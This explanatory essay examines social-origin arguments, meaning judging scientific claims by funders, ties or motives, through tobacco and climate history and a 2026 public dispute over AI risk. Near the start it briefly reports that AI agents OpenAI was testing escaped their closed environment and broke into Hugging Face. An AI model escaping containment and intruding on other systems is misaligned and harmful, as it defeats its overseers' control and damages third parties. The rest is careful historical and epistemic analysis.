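# When Does Exposing Who Is Behind a Scientific Claim Count Against It? Tobacco, Climate and AI Risk

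## What is a social-origin argument?

A social-origin argument is an argument that a claim deserves less belief because of who funds, employs, befriends or gains from the people who make it. The best-known examples come from historians who traced tobacco and oil money to contrarians, the scientists and commentators who disputed the established findings on smoking or climate. In the autumn of 2026, people on both sides of a public dispute over artificial intelligence (AI) made many such arguments.

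The dispute concerned AI risk, the claim that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, including loss of human control or human extinction. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. About 1,300 employees of American AI companies then signed an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, and warned in a post on X that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the companies and the government to work together to limit the pace of development. Here, "warners" are people who think AI risk is serious, and "AI risk sceptics" are people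 who think it is negligible, speculative or a distraction.

Some critics responded to people who warned about AI risk by looking into who paid them and whom they knew. They found links to effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement with large donors that counts AI risk among its priorities. According to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, the movement formed in the late 2000s around attempts to measure how much good a charity does. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* presented the summer's events as a campaign planned by people in the movement. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

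Other writers compared the AI companies themselves to tobacco and oil companies. Robinson Meyer, in Heatmap's *Climate Is Looming Over the AI Existential Risk Conversation* (2026), described a huge firm whose own researcher concludes that its products threaten humanity, then revealed that the firm was Exxon in the late 1970s. Olivia Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, argued that AI companies, like cigarette makers, knowingly mislead the public to sell a product. An opinion writer in ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* drew on both industries to suggest that talk of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, diverts attention from insecure products, surveillance and data centres' electricity use.

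The comparison with tobacco is complicated because cigarette companies denied a danger, whereas the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI are asserting one. A reader who distrusts a company because of its commercial interest still has to work out which of its statements serve that interest, and writers who use the analogy reach different answers.

### Money, ties and motive

Social-origin arguments come in three forms, and one case from the history of smoking illustrates them all. In 1954 the American cigarette manufacturers set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and hired Clarence Cook Little, a respected geneticist, as its scientific director. For years Little told the press that nobody had proved that smoking causes lung cancer. A critic could point out that the companies paid for the committee (money). The critic could add that a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, had advised the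 companies to create it and supplied the man who ran its office (personal and institutional ties). Or the critic could say that Little had built his career on the inheritance of cancer in mice and was inclined to blame heredity, while his employers wanted to keep selling cigarettes (ideology or motive).

The plainest social-origin argument is about money. In *Searching for Relevance, Cash, and the Means to Control All, the UN*, David Wojick made it in 2026 against people who warn about AI risk. He argued that EA organisations pass donations to campaign groups, which increase the alarm the money was meant to address, and that greater alarm brings in more money. He cited a list of 36 groups that had together received almost half a billion dollars from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic organisation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective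 Altruism, told AFP that global health and development has for years received much more of the movement's money than AI has. That corrects a picture of EA as an AI lobby, but it doesn't answer Wojick's point about the AI groups.

Money can affect what the public hears in two ways, which critics often confuse. A payment may change what someone says, or a funder may find and employ people who already say what it wants. Clarence Little seems to be mostly an example of the second, since he favoured heredity as an explanation of cancer well before the cigarette companies hired him. The public hears more of the funder's opinion in either case, but only a changed opinion is a sign of insincerity. The funding effect, the measured tendency of sponsored research to favour its sponsor, is not necessarily a sign of insincerity either, because a sponsor can produce it by choosing its researchers carefully,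 without asking any of them to lie.

An argument from ties does not require that anyone was paid. Its usual tool is network analysis, which maps ties of money, authorship or membership between people and organisations to show how a position spreads. Writers at the Stanford Review used this approach when they noted that two nonprofits had supported the employees' open letter. A leader of one, they wrote, had held an account on EA's online forum since 2015 and had later worked for a philanthropy that took $17.9 million from a fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder since convicted of fraud. They also noted that the founder of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, had held a forum account since 2014, and that one of the investigators had married a researcher who once shared a home with Amodei.

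Ties like these are real, and some are close, but a map of them doesn't show the direction of influence. People who already worry about the same thing join the same forums, take jobs at the same few organisations and sometimes marry each other, so we would expect a dense cluster whether the worry led to the friendships or spread through them. A map of the people who established that smoking causes lung cancer would look much the same. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, whose 1950 study of London hospital patients did much to settle the matter, worked in the same research unit.

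Arguments from ideology or motive appeal to the speaker's beliefs or desires. DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* announces a map of the EA network but relies mostly on a description of the movement's ethics. It claims that effective altruists count future lives alongside present ones, so they treat extinction as an almost infinite loss and any chance of it above zero as outweighing everything else. On this account, they have no need to show how AI would kill anyone, and they would be just as frightened in a world without AI. If this description were accurate, it would damage their case, because a fear that does not depend on facts about AI is no guide to those facts. But a summary of EA's moral philosophy can't show whether the description fits the people who are actually warning about AI.

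When the speakers are companies, the supposed motive is commercial or political. Garance Burke of the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), asked what the firms had to gain from their warnings, and suggested that the answer might lie in the coming US midterm elections and in the companies' planned stock market listings. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, collected the motives that commentators had proposed:

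- The companies advertise the power of their products by calling them dangerous.
- They distract the public from present harms such as plagiarism and water use.
- They hope for rules that only a few large firms could meet, which would shut out competitors.

Alexander thinks all of these stories are false, partly because the executives were giving the same warnings before they had companies to enrich. His reply is also about origins, because in it he argues only that profit can't be the reason these people call AI dangerous, not that they are right.

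### What the argument is supposed to prove

If a newspaper reader in 1955 learned who paid Clarence Little, she might draw any of three conclusions. People who make social-origin arguments often switch between these conclusions without noticing.

1. Little's claim is false.
2. Little's word carries less weight than it seemed to.
3. She now knows why so many people believe that scientists are divided about smoking.

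Learning that tobacco companies paid Little is not enough to conclude that his claim is false. It is false, because smoking causes lung cancer, but the reason to think so is first-order evidence, which is evidence about the matter itself (tumour rates, temperatures, tests of AI systems) rather than about the people making claims. Doll and Hill had first-order evidence from their patients. If those patients had shown no link between cigarettes and cancer, the companies would still have paid Little, and he would have been correct.

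The reader is justified in drawing the more modest conclusion that Little's opinion deserves less weight. If she believed the case against cigarettes was unproven mainly because a distinguished geneticist said so, she should now believe it less firmly. But losing a reason to believe something does not give her a reason to believe the opposite. Discounting Little returns her roughly to where she stood before she read his remarks, and she then has to look at the hospital studies herself or find someone who has looked at them and doesn't work for Little's employer.

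The conclusion about spread concerns what the public believed, not what smoking does to the lungs. Little's office could supply any reporter with a quotation, and a reporter who wanted two sides to the story would use it. This partly explains why readers thought the experts were evenly split when they were not. It would be a fair explanation even if Little had been right, since spreading true beliefs also takes money. The American Cancer Society paid for one of the large American studies that linked cigarettes to early death and worked hard to publicise the danger, and nobody thinks the danger is less real because of that.

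An explanation of this kind can also fail because the cause is too small for the effect. John Robson, a commentator who considers global warming mild and mostly natural, raised this objection to the story about Exxon in *Artificial insinuations*, a reply to Meyer. He described the company's campaign as a few full-page newspaper advertisements and asked how so little could have undone thirty years of well-funded climate activism. His description leaves out the lobby groups and think tanks that historians include in the campaign, but his question is reasonable. Anyone who says that money spread a belief should give some account of how much was spent and on what.

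The critics of 2026 drew all three conclusions. Trump dismissed talk of AI's dangers as a "HOAX" designed to help China, inferring from a supposed motive that the claims were false. Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, concluded only that the AI billionaires' word deserved less weight, which is a coherent and fairly rare position. According to Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech*, she said that people could not really trust anything the billionaires say, but she also granted that their warnings deserve to be heeded and asked legislators to listen to independent experts.

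The Stanford Review's argument is harder to classify. Most of its writers' evidence is about how the warnings spread. For instance, the *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his resignation post appeared, and his account was less than a week old with no followers. Those details suggest that he arranged the publicity beforehand, but they have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, and a sincere man who wanted the world to listen would also have contacted a newspaper first. Near the end, the writers concede that the warners' recommendations might well reduce the risk. They then ask whether safety is only a cover for the movement's "ultimate motives", inviting readers to distrust the warners because of evidence about their press relations.

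### Four terms

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating a claim as false only because of where it came from ("genetic" here refers to genesis, not heredity). Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream of a snake biting its own tail. The dream is not evidence for or against the structure. The same entry notes that a liar's testimony deserves little credit, but a liar's argument should still be judged by its premises and logic.

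Sociologists of science study the origins of beliefs to explain them, not to evaluate them. Under the symmetry principle, which David Bloor set out in 1976, sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. A sociologist who follows it cannot explain Little's opinion by his salary and Doll's by the facts alone, but has to ask about the training, employers and loyalties of both men. The sociologist can still think that one of them had better evidence.

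Constructivism is the view that scientific facts are established through social processes such as negotiation, persuasion and institution-building. *Laboratory Life* (1979), by Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, is a famous early example. It describes how researchers at a Californian laboratory turned disputed readings about a hormone into an accepted fact. Constructivists disagree about how large a role nature plays in this process. A hostile reader can easily take "people constructed this fact" to mean "people made this up".

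Agnotology is the study of how ignorance and doubt are produced, sometimes deliberately. The historian Robert Proctor, who named the field, worked for many years on the cigarette industry. Agnotology is in tension with the symmetry principle, since agnotologists often attribute doubt about the harms of smoking to money while treating those harms as already known.

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the best-known account of the tobacco and climate contrarians, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the funding and connections of the people who disputed the science. They are easy to confuse with critics of science such as Latour, who did not do that work. Latour's well-known regret appeared in a 2004 essay, where he wondered whether critics like himself had armed the people who deny global warming, so it can't have been about *Merchants of Doubt*.

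## What did historians show about the tobacco and climate contrarians?

Doctors, chemists and climate scientists discovered that smoking causes lung cancer and that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, largely before any outsider had read the companies' private files. Historians explained why so many people went on doubting these findings.

### What doctors knew about smoking by 1964

By 1900 the medical literature had recorded only about 140 cases of lung cancer. By the 1920s surgeons saw the disease regularly and suspected cigarettes, along with asphalt dust from new roads, factory smoke and the poison gas of the First World War. Proctor's *The history of the discovery of the cigarette–lung cancer link* describes four bodies of evidence that together singled out cigarettes.

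Much of that evidence came from comparing people who had lung cancer with people who did not. Franz Hermann Müller of Cologne Hospital published the first such study in 1939, and found that 86 people with lung cancer were far more likely to have smoked than a similar number without it. Five more studies of smokers and lung cancer appeared in 1950, including Doll and Hill's. A man who knows he has lung cancer may remember smoking more than he did, so researchers also recorded the habits of healthy people and waited to see who died. Doll and Hill reported in 1954 that smoking 35 or more cigarettes a day multiplied the odds of dying from lung cancer by 40.

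Laboratory work also linked smoking to cancer. In 1953 Ernst Wynder, Evarts Graham and Adele Croninger produced tumours in mice by painting cigarette tar on their shaved backs. Pathologists found that smoke deadens the cilia, the tiny hairs that sweep dirt out of the airways, and in 1956 Anderson Hilding showed that this happens in the same places where lung cancers tend to start. Chemists found that the smoke contained substances they already knew, from studying coal tar, to cause cancer.

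Each method can go wrong in its own way, since mouse skin is not a human lung and patients misremember. But a mistake in the mouse experiments could not have affected Müller's data on his patients' smoking, and it is hard to think of one error that would have misled the doctors, the pathologists and the chemists. The researchers also worked for different employers in Germany, Argentina, Britain and the United States. In 1954 the American Cancer Society's board declared "without dissent" that the evidence showed an association between smoking and lung cancer, and cancer authorities in five European countries reached similar conclusions.

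The American government gave its formal verdict on smoking in a 1964 report. The Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, had appointed the committee that wrote it and had let the tobacco industry reject any candidate. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, the committee combined 25 studies that compared patients with healthy people and found that the odds of having lung cancer were 5.43 times as high for smokers as for non-smokers. In seven studies that followed people over time, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers.

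The committee also considered two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no extra deaths among the company's heavily smoking workforce. It rejected them for "major defects" that would have ruined the studies whoever had paid for them. The company had compared its workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to hold a job, so the workers were bound to look healthy. The company had also failed to record which workers smoked.

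### The Plaza Hotel and the call for more research

The mouse experiment frightened the cigarette companies more than the hospital studies had. *Life* gave it several pages, *Time* quoted Graham as saying that the case against tobacco was now beyond doubt, and the companies' share prices fell. On 14 December 1953 the heads of the largest American manufacturers except Liggett met at the Plaza Hotel in Manhattan to plan a response. John W. Hill of Hill & Knowlton advised them. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, and that research could itself create doubt.

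In 1954 the tobacco companies announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, directed by Clarence Little, with full-page advertisements in 448 newspapers. Proctor tells its history in the opening chapter of Proctor and Schiebinger's *Agnotology* (2008). The committee, which was later renamed, spent hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly on basic biochemistry, and very little of the work concerned smoking. The spending let the companies tell the public that they were studying the problem, and it also gained them allies. Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, argues that the campaign depended on giving university scientists a financial tie to the industry.

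The tobacco companies' call for more research was hard to answer because only an experiment that deliberately gave people cancer would have met their standard, and nobody could run one. They dismissed population studies as mere statistics, and when researchers gave mice cancer, they said that mice are not people. Meanwhile the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, sent hundreds of thousands of doctors a newsletter with headlines such as "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men" and articles that blamed viruses, air pollution and feather mites from pet birds. Some of those articles may have been accurate, and a doctor who checked them one at a time might have found little to object to, because the editors deceived readers by leaving things out.

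In 1969 an official at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson summed up the policy in an internal memo as "Doubt is our product", explaining that doubt was the best means of competing with the facts the public already had in mind. A few years later Fred Panzer, a vice-president of the Tobacco Institute, described the aim as creating doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it". In the 1980s Philip Morris made it a strategic objective to maintain scientific doubt about second-hand smoke, and the European Environment Agency considers the industry's work on that subject a repetition of the 1950s.

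The effect of all this is harder to judge. In a 1954 Gallup poll, 41% of Americans said smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. In 1960 only a third of American doctors called it a major cause. Cigarette consumption per person dipped in 1953 and then recovered. Proctor calculates that millions of people would have lived longer if the decline that followed the 1964 report had started ten years earlier.

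That calculation assumes that the companies' campaign was what held back the decline, but there were other obstacles. In the 1960 poll nearly half the doctors were smokers themselves, which gave them their own reasons to doubt that cigarettes kill. The best direct evidence of the campaign's effect comes from the industry, which hired market researchers in 1973 to test one of its films. Before the screening 74.9% of viewers agreed that smoking causes lung cancer, and afterwards 57.1% did. This shows that the propaganda could change minds, though not for how long. Berridge (2006), in *The Policy Response to the Smoking and Lung Cancer Connection*, notes that British tobacco companies were closer to the government than American ones and relied less on publicity. She attributes Britain's hesitant official response in the 1950s only partly to the industry and the financial importance of tobacco.

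### What the lawsuits brought out

In 1960 a critic could point out that the tobacco companies paid for the research committee, but could not prove that the companies did not believe what they told the public. The proof came later, first from leaked papers and then from lawsuits by smokers and American states. Researchers published the first studies of the industry's internal documents in 1995. In 1998 the Master Settlement Agreement, which ended the states' claims, forced the companies to put tens of millions of documents on the internet.

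Proctor quotes a series of private judgements from these files, all by people who worked for the industry or at its expense:

- In 1946 Harris Parmele, director of research at Lorillard, wrote that there was just enough evidence to justify presuming that tobacco contributes to cancer.
- In 1953 Claude Teague surveyed the published research for the senior managers of R.J. Reynolds and told them that clinical data were confirming the link.
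- The same year the American Tobacco Company secretly paid a paper manufacturer's laboratory for animal tests to find out whether the tobacco or the cigarette paper was to blame. It was the tobacco.
- In 1958 three scientists from British American Tobacco toured the United States and consulted dozens of experts inside and outside the industry. All but one believed that the link with cancer was proved.
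- In 1962 Alan Rodgman, a chemist at Reynolds, called the evidence for the link "overwhelming" and the evidence against it "scant".

These documents show that the companies' own researchers had read the same papers as everyone else and drawn the same conclusion, while the companies went on denying it until the end of the century. Apart from the secret animal tests, the documents add almost nothing to the evidence about cancer. Teague, for example, was summarising published papers.

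Historians and lawyers picked these quotations out of millions of pages, so they may not be typical. The best evidence that they are is the 1958 tour, because the three visitors were collecting opinions for their own employer and had no reason to exaggerate the agreement. Anyone can also search the archive for company scientists who sincerely rejected the link. The documents are stronger evidence against the firms than against all the scientists who took their money, since some, like Little, may have believed what they said.

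### Historians in the witness box

In the same lawsuits, the industry argued both that everyone had always known smoking was dangerous, so smokers had only themselves to blame, and that nobody had yet proved it, so the companies had no duty to warn. Because these were claims about the past, the companies' lawyers needed academic historians to support them. By 2005, according to Proctor and Schiebinger's volume, at least 36 historians had testified for the industry and three, including Proctor, had testified against it. The medical historian Kenneth Ludmerer, a frequent industry witness, testified that there was room for "responsible disagreement" about the hazards even after the 1964 report.

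The companies also paid for historical writing, much as they paid some sociologists. In 1987 Philip Morris started Project Cosmic, intended as a worldwide network of scientists and historians who would write the history of drug use. David Musto of Yale received almost $500,000, and the company valued his work for presenting a moderate view of drugs in the media. David Harley of Oxford published an article on the beginnings of the tobacco controversy in a leading journal of medical history. He thanked Daniel Ennis for encouraging his interest in the subject but did not tell readers that the encouragement had included a large amount of Philip Morris's money. Proctor later wrote about another of these historians, John Burnham, in the journal *Isis*, in an article that Proctor's Stanford University page lists as "From Maverick to Mole".

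Proctor applied to his own colleagues the method that historians had used on scientists, and it has the same limits there. The count of 36 historians testifying for the industry and three against it shows that the industry's lawyers wanted historians and could afford them. It doesn't measure what historians in general thought, because each side picks its own witnesses. Anyone who trusts the 36 less because they testified for one side should also trust Proctor somewhat less, because he testified for the other.

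But Proctor also makes an objection that doesn't depend on anyone's pay. The industry's historians testified about what scientists and newspapers had said at a given date. They treated the disagreement they found as natural, when the companies had spent large sums producing it. A jury could check this objection against the archives. Harley's silence about his funding is a separate fault. His article may be accurate, but readers who did not know about the money could not consider why a cigarette company might want to pay for it.

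### The same names in one dispute after another

Oreskes and Conway began by identifying the people attacking Oreskes, rather than by tracing money. In his April 2026 essay *My 2010 ‘Climate Book of the Year’*, Hulme describes how their book came about. In 2004 Oreskes published a short essay in *Science* on the agreement among climate scientists. She had examined the summaries of 928 research papers and found none that rejected the view that human activity is warming the planet. She then received threatening phone calls and hostile emails. When she told Conway about this at a conference in Bavaria that year, he asked who her attackers were and recognised them as the people who had attacked Sherwood Rowland, one of the chemists who discovered the threat to the ozone layer.

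*Merchants of Doubt* centres on four physicists. Frederick Seitz had been president of the National Academy of Sciences and had then advised R.J. Reynolds on distributing its medical research grants. Robert Jastrow had founded a NASA institute, and William Nierenberg had directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. These three set up the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984 to defend President Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles from space. The fourth, Fred Singer, attacked the evidence on second-hand smoke, acid rain and the ozone layer. All four then disputed the evidence on global warming.

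Oreskes and Conway followed a few men from one dispute to the next and showed that they claimed to find fatal flaws in epidemiology, ozone chemistry and climate science. In each case, the remedy would have been government regulation. Finding a flaw in another field's work is normal and useful, but this pattern suggests that the men disliked regulation first and then looked for faults in the science. Following people this way would make anyone's career look more repetitive than it was. Even so, a man who was just sceptical by temperament should sometimes have doubted a finding that industry liked.

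Oreskes and Conway explain this behaviour mainly by conviction. The four had made their careers in the Cold War, believed that free markets protected political freedom, and saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism. Pay fits the record less well, because no single industry had a stake in missile defence, acid rain, the ozone layer and cigarettes. Oil and gas companies did help to fund the Marshall Institute, according to *A Closer Look at Climate Change Skepticism*. The same article quotes Claire Parkinson, a NASA climatologist, who complained that people accuse any scientist outside the mainstream of having been bought by the oil industry, which she said is "not always true". The history of the four supports her, since they held their opinions before the oil companies had any use for them.

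Hulme, a career climate researcher, thinks the book never examined these men's motives thoroughly. He prefers the work of Myanna Lahsen, an anthropologist of science who interviewed many of the sceptics. She noticed that many were physicists or experimenters who distrusted computer models, and that conservative groups could therefore recruit them as authorities against climate science. Distrust of models is a more respectable reason for doubt than hostility to regulation, and it may well be part of the truth, but it can't explain why Singer also disputed the harm done by second-hand smoke.

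The dispute about Nierenberg is sharper. In 1983 he chaired a National Academy committee that reported on carbon dioxide and climate. Oreskes and Conway argue that the committee's natural scientists described a serious problem, and that Nierenberg's summary sided with its economists, who advised waiting and adapting. His son, Nicolas Nierenberg, and co-authors (2010) replied that the summary stated the committee's shared view and that advice to study the problem before acting was ordinary at the time. The committee's drafts and letters can show whether its members agreed with the summary, so the question doesn't depend on how much readers discount a son's defence of his father. If the son is right, the book is wrong about this episode, but its case would still stand on what the Marshall Institute published later, when the evidence for human-caused warming was much stronger.

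Other critics accept Oreskes and Conway's account but doubt how much it explains. The sociologist Brian Wynne, reviewing the book in *Nature*, admired the archival work but asked why doubt about science is such an effective weapon. He answered that governments and campaigners ask science to settle disputes that are really about values, so anyone who dislikes the policy has a reason to attack the science. Reiner Grundmann objected that political decisions never follow directly from evidence, so the contrarians may have delayed less than Oreskes and Conway suppose. Hulme adds that the book, which has received more than 8,900 citations, has led scholars elsewhere to give American climate politics too much weight. These criticisms concern how much influence the contrarians had, which historians can't easily measure by studying a handful of people in detail.

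### Counting the money and the ties

Early quantitative work by sociologists concentrated on think tanks, the policy institutes that employed or published many contrarians. According to *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation*, conservative think tanks were linked to 130 of the 141 books that promoted environmental scepticism between 1972 and 2005. *Foundations of climate change denial* describes a study in which Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap sorted 224 documents that 14 such institutes posted between 1990 and 1997. They found three main claims: the evidence for warming is weak, warming would be good for us, and policies against it would do more harm than good. Only the first is wholly a dispute about climate science; an economist, for example, could accept all of the climate science and still argue for the third.

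In *Institutionalizing delay* (2014), the sociologist Robert Brulle used tax records to identify 91 American organisations that opposed action on climate change. Between 2003 and 2010 they had a combined income of just over $900 million a year, and 140 foundations gave them grants worth $558 million over the whole period. This only partly answers John Robson, who doubted that a few newspaper advertisements could have outweighed decades of activism, because most of the organisations worked on many subjects, from taxes to schools, and the tax records do not show how much they spent on climate. Some newspapers nevertheless reported the total as spending on climate denial. A later study by Brulle and colleagues, covering 2003 to 2018, found that 74% of the contributions came from sources that nobody could identify, according to the Climate Social Science Network's *Obstructing action* (2021).

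Justin Farrell, a sociologist at Yale, mapped the connections among 164 contrarian organisations in *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement* (Farrell 2015). He collected 4,556 people with ties to these organisations and counted two organisations as connected if they shared a person, such as a board member. He then used tax records to identify which had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family's foundations between 1993 and 2013. Organisations that had taken money from either source were significantly more central by a standard measure called betweenness, which counts how often an organisation lies on the shortest path between two others. The amount made no detectable difference, and neither did the organisation's total wealth. Farrell concluded that the tie to a funder mattered because it admitted an organisation to a well-connected inner circle.

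He also asked whether these organisations' language reached the press. He gathered 40,785 of their documents, more than 39 million words, and compared them with articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Times* and *USA Today*, with the speeches and papers of presidents, and with the record of Congress. His measure was cosine similarity, which treats each text as a list of word counts:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

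The result is 0 when two texts have no words in common and 1 when they use words in the same proportions. Suppose a think tank's article uses "uncertain" three times and "warming" four times, and a newspaper story uses "uncertain" four times and "warming" three. Their similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Before comparing texts, Farrell compressed the counts mathematically so that related words would count as similar.

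The organisations' similarity to the news lay between 0.15 and 0.25, consistently higher than their similarity to presidents or Congress, and it tended to rise over the twenty years. Their similarity to presidents also rose, but their similarity to Congress showed no clear growth. Organisations with ExxonMobil or Koch money sounded more like the newspapers than the others did, even after Farrell controlled for age, wealth, type and network position. The type of organisation made a bigger difference than the money, and advocacy groups sounded most like the press.

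The study shows that corporate money and prominence went together, but not which came first. It would make sense for a company to fund organisations that were already well connected. The language measure also doesn't distinguish between making a claim and denying it. In the example above, the similarity would still have been 0.96 if the newspaper story had said four times that warming was "no longer uncertain". An article that quotes a think tank in order to refute it can therefore score as similar to the think tank's own writing.

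A companion study, *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (Farrell, 2015), looked at which subjects the organisations wrote about. According to a summary by the World Economic Forum (2015), some themes became more common in the writing of groups with corporate funding, including the idea that the climate changes in natural cycles. As with Clarence Little, the companies may have chosen to fund groups that already held these views.

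### What Exxon's scientists predicted

In 2015, journalists discovered the nearest climate equivalent of the tobacco archives, Exxon memos from the late 1970s that warned of "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". Historians had studied the wording of such documents, but nobody had checked the numbers in them until Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) did so in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*. They went through more than 100 reports that the company's scientists had produced between 1977 and 2014, found 12 with temperature projections, and compared the projections with the warming that followed.

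On average, Exxon's scientists projected that the planet would warm by 0.20 °C per decade, give or take 0.04. Between 63% and 83% of their projections proved accurate, according to CNN's *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes, 2023) adds that the forecasts were at least as skilful as those of university and government modellers, and that Exxon's scientists correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age. In public the company took a different line, running a newspaper advertisement in 2000 headed "Unsettled Science".

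Exxon disputes the conclusion that it knew and hid the truth. The word "knew" does need some care, because a projection made in 1980 was a forecast, and the company's managers could reasonably have wondered whether it would come true. They had less excuse by 2000, because the planet had been warming roughly as their scientists expected and other research groups had reached the same result. Readers who distrust Oreskes, a long-standing critic of the company, can repeat the comparison, because the projections are printed in the documents and the temperatures are public.

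Exxon's forecasts agreed with what academic scientists were publishing at the same time, so a citizen in the 1980s did not need the company's files to learn whether carbon dioxide would warm the planet. But someone who had read the advertisement in 2000 might have wondered whether Exxon had found a weakness in the science that the universities had missed. The files would have shown them that the company's own scientists had been forecasting the warming since 1977.

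## Was the same argument used against scientists who were right?

Cigarette companies, and later opponents of climate policy, also investigated their critics' money, friends and motives. Several of the researchers they targeted were right about the science, so these cases show the limits of judging a scientific claim by who is behind it.

### A sociologist looks at the anti-smoking movement

By the late 1970s campaigners were arguing that smokers harmed other people as well as themselves, both through their smoke and by costing everybody else money through medical bills, fires and days off work. The tobacco companies responded in 1979 with the Social Costs/Social Values project, which ran for ten years. According to *Social Costs/Social Values Project*, a page on SourceWatch, a wiki that tracks corporate public relations, the companies commissioned academics to argue that smoking was normal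 behaviour and benefited society.

The companies ran the project through a joint body, the International Committee on Smoking Issues. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* reports that members of its medical working group criticised the committee's position papers as biased and inaccurate, and called the plan to pursue only favourable research "unethical" and "downright stupid". The board disbanded the group in September 1979. A second group, on the social acceptability of smoking, lasted much longer. Its members warned that the industry would keep losing ground until the public believed that smoke did not hurt bystanders.

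So the industry knew that the health question mattered most, but the social scientists it hired avoided it. Landman, who studied the project, lists some of the arguments they produced: smoking has social benefits, cigarette taxes fall hardest on the poor, and anti-tobacco campaigners act out of self-interest. The tax argument is reasonable, and a cancer doctor could accept it. Accusing campaigners of self-interest is a social-origin argument.

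Peter Berger was the most eminent of the sociologists involved. With Thomas Luckmann he had written *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966), a widely read book about how people's shared sense of what is real grows out of their everyday dealings. SourceWatch's *Peter L. Berger* quotes a 1980 industry progress report on his main assignment, which was to show that "anti-smoking activists have a special agenda which serves their own purposes". He described the movement as a struggle of richer and better-educated people against poorer ones, and as something like a religion whose believers punished smokers with taxes and fines. In a chapter for the industry-funded book *Smoking and Society* (1986), he called it a "health cult" with doctors for priests and hospitals for sanctuaries.

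Some of this was probably true. Educated people gave up cigarettes sooner than others, and some campaigners were zealots. But the Victorians who campaigned for clean drinking water were also mostly well-off, often pious, and keen to change the habits of the poor, and dirty water still spread cholera. Even if Berger was right about every campaigner's social class, that was no reason to think second-hand smoke was safe.

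The evidence on whether Berger hid his connection with the industry is mixed. Landman, Cortese and Glantz (2008), in *Tobacco industry sociological programs to influence public beliefs about smoking*, write that the project's social scientists spread their arguments "without fully acknowledging their relationship with the industry". Berger seems to be a partial exception, because according to SourceWatch he disclosed his affiliation in the 1986 chapter. The same page also reports that the industry paid him through an account its lawyers ran to conceal payments. Both can be true, since an author can disclose a tie without saying how he is paid. An anti-smoking foundation funded SourceWatch's tobacco pages, which is a reason for some caution, but the wiki gives archive numbers for the main documents, so readers can check them.

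Berger may well have meant what he wrote. He had published his misgivings about the movement in a magazine in November 1977, before the project existed, so the companies apparently hired a man who already agreed with them, as they had with Clarence Little. The sociologist Mark Carrigan was more troubled by the use of his discipline. *What does public sociology have to say about sociologists* (Carrigan, 2017) calls Berger's work "critical sociology deployed on behalf of the powerful". Sociologists are used to showing that a group with a noble cause is pursuing its own interests, but usually about powerful groups. Berger made this argument about doctors and campaigners on behalf of Philip Morris.

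### The people who wrote in about Stanton Glantz

Stanton Glantz, a heart researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, attracted more personal attention. In 1990 he and William Parmley estimated that second-hand smoke killed about 53,000 American non-smokers a year, 37,000 of them from heart disease. They published the work in *Circulation* the following January. In 2006 the Surgeon General concluded that second-hand smoke causes heart disease.

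*Circulation* printed three letters criticising the article. In *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Undermine Policy-Relevant Research*, Landman and Glantz (2009) used about 500 documents, most of them in the industry's archives, to show that all three letters came from the tobacco industry and that only one disclosed it. Larry Holcomb, a zoologist, billed the Tobacco Institute $3,825 for his response, at $225 an hour. The biochemist Joseph Wu faxed three drafts to an industry law firm for suggestions, and the Institute paid him $3,867 even though the journal rejected his letter.

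Holcomb's objections were plausible. He said that the studies had failed to allow for differences in diet, and people who live with smokers may also eat worse than people who don't. A scientist with no connection to tobacco could have made the same criticism, and Glantz and Parmley would have owed him an answer. The harm came from the missing disclosure, because readers who saw several apparently unconnected critics would naturally take them as a sign of wide professional doubt.

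The industry then attacked Glantz's funding. In 1994 the National Cancer Institute, a federal agency, gave him $598,686 over three years to study tobacco policy, including tobacco companies' donations to state legislators. A Philip Morris document called "Action Plan: Scientists" proposed questioning researchers' "credibility and their integrity", attacking the use of public funds for anti-tobacco research, and getting other people to place advertisements. Glantz was the only researcher it named. In March 1995 an advertisement against him appeared in the *Washington Times* under the name of the 130/10 Club, supposedly a group of citizens who each gave $10 a month to expose government waste. The man who ran the club was also president of a smokers' group that Philip Morris supported.

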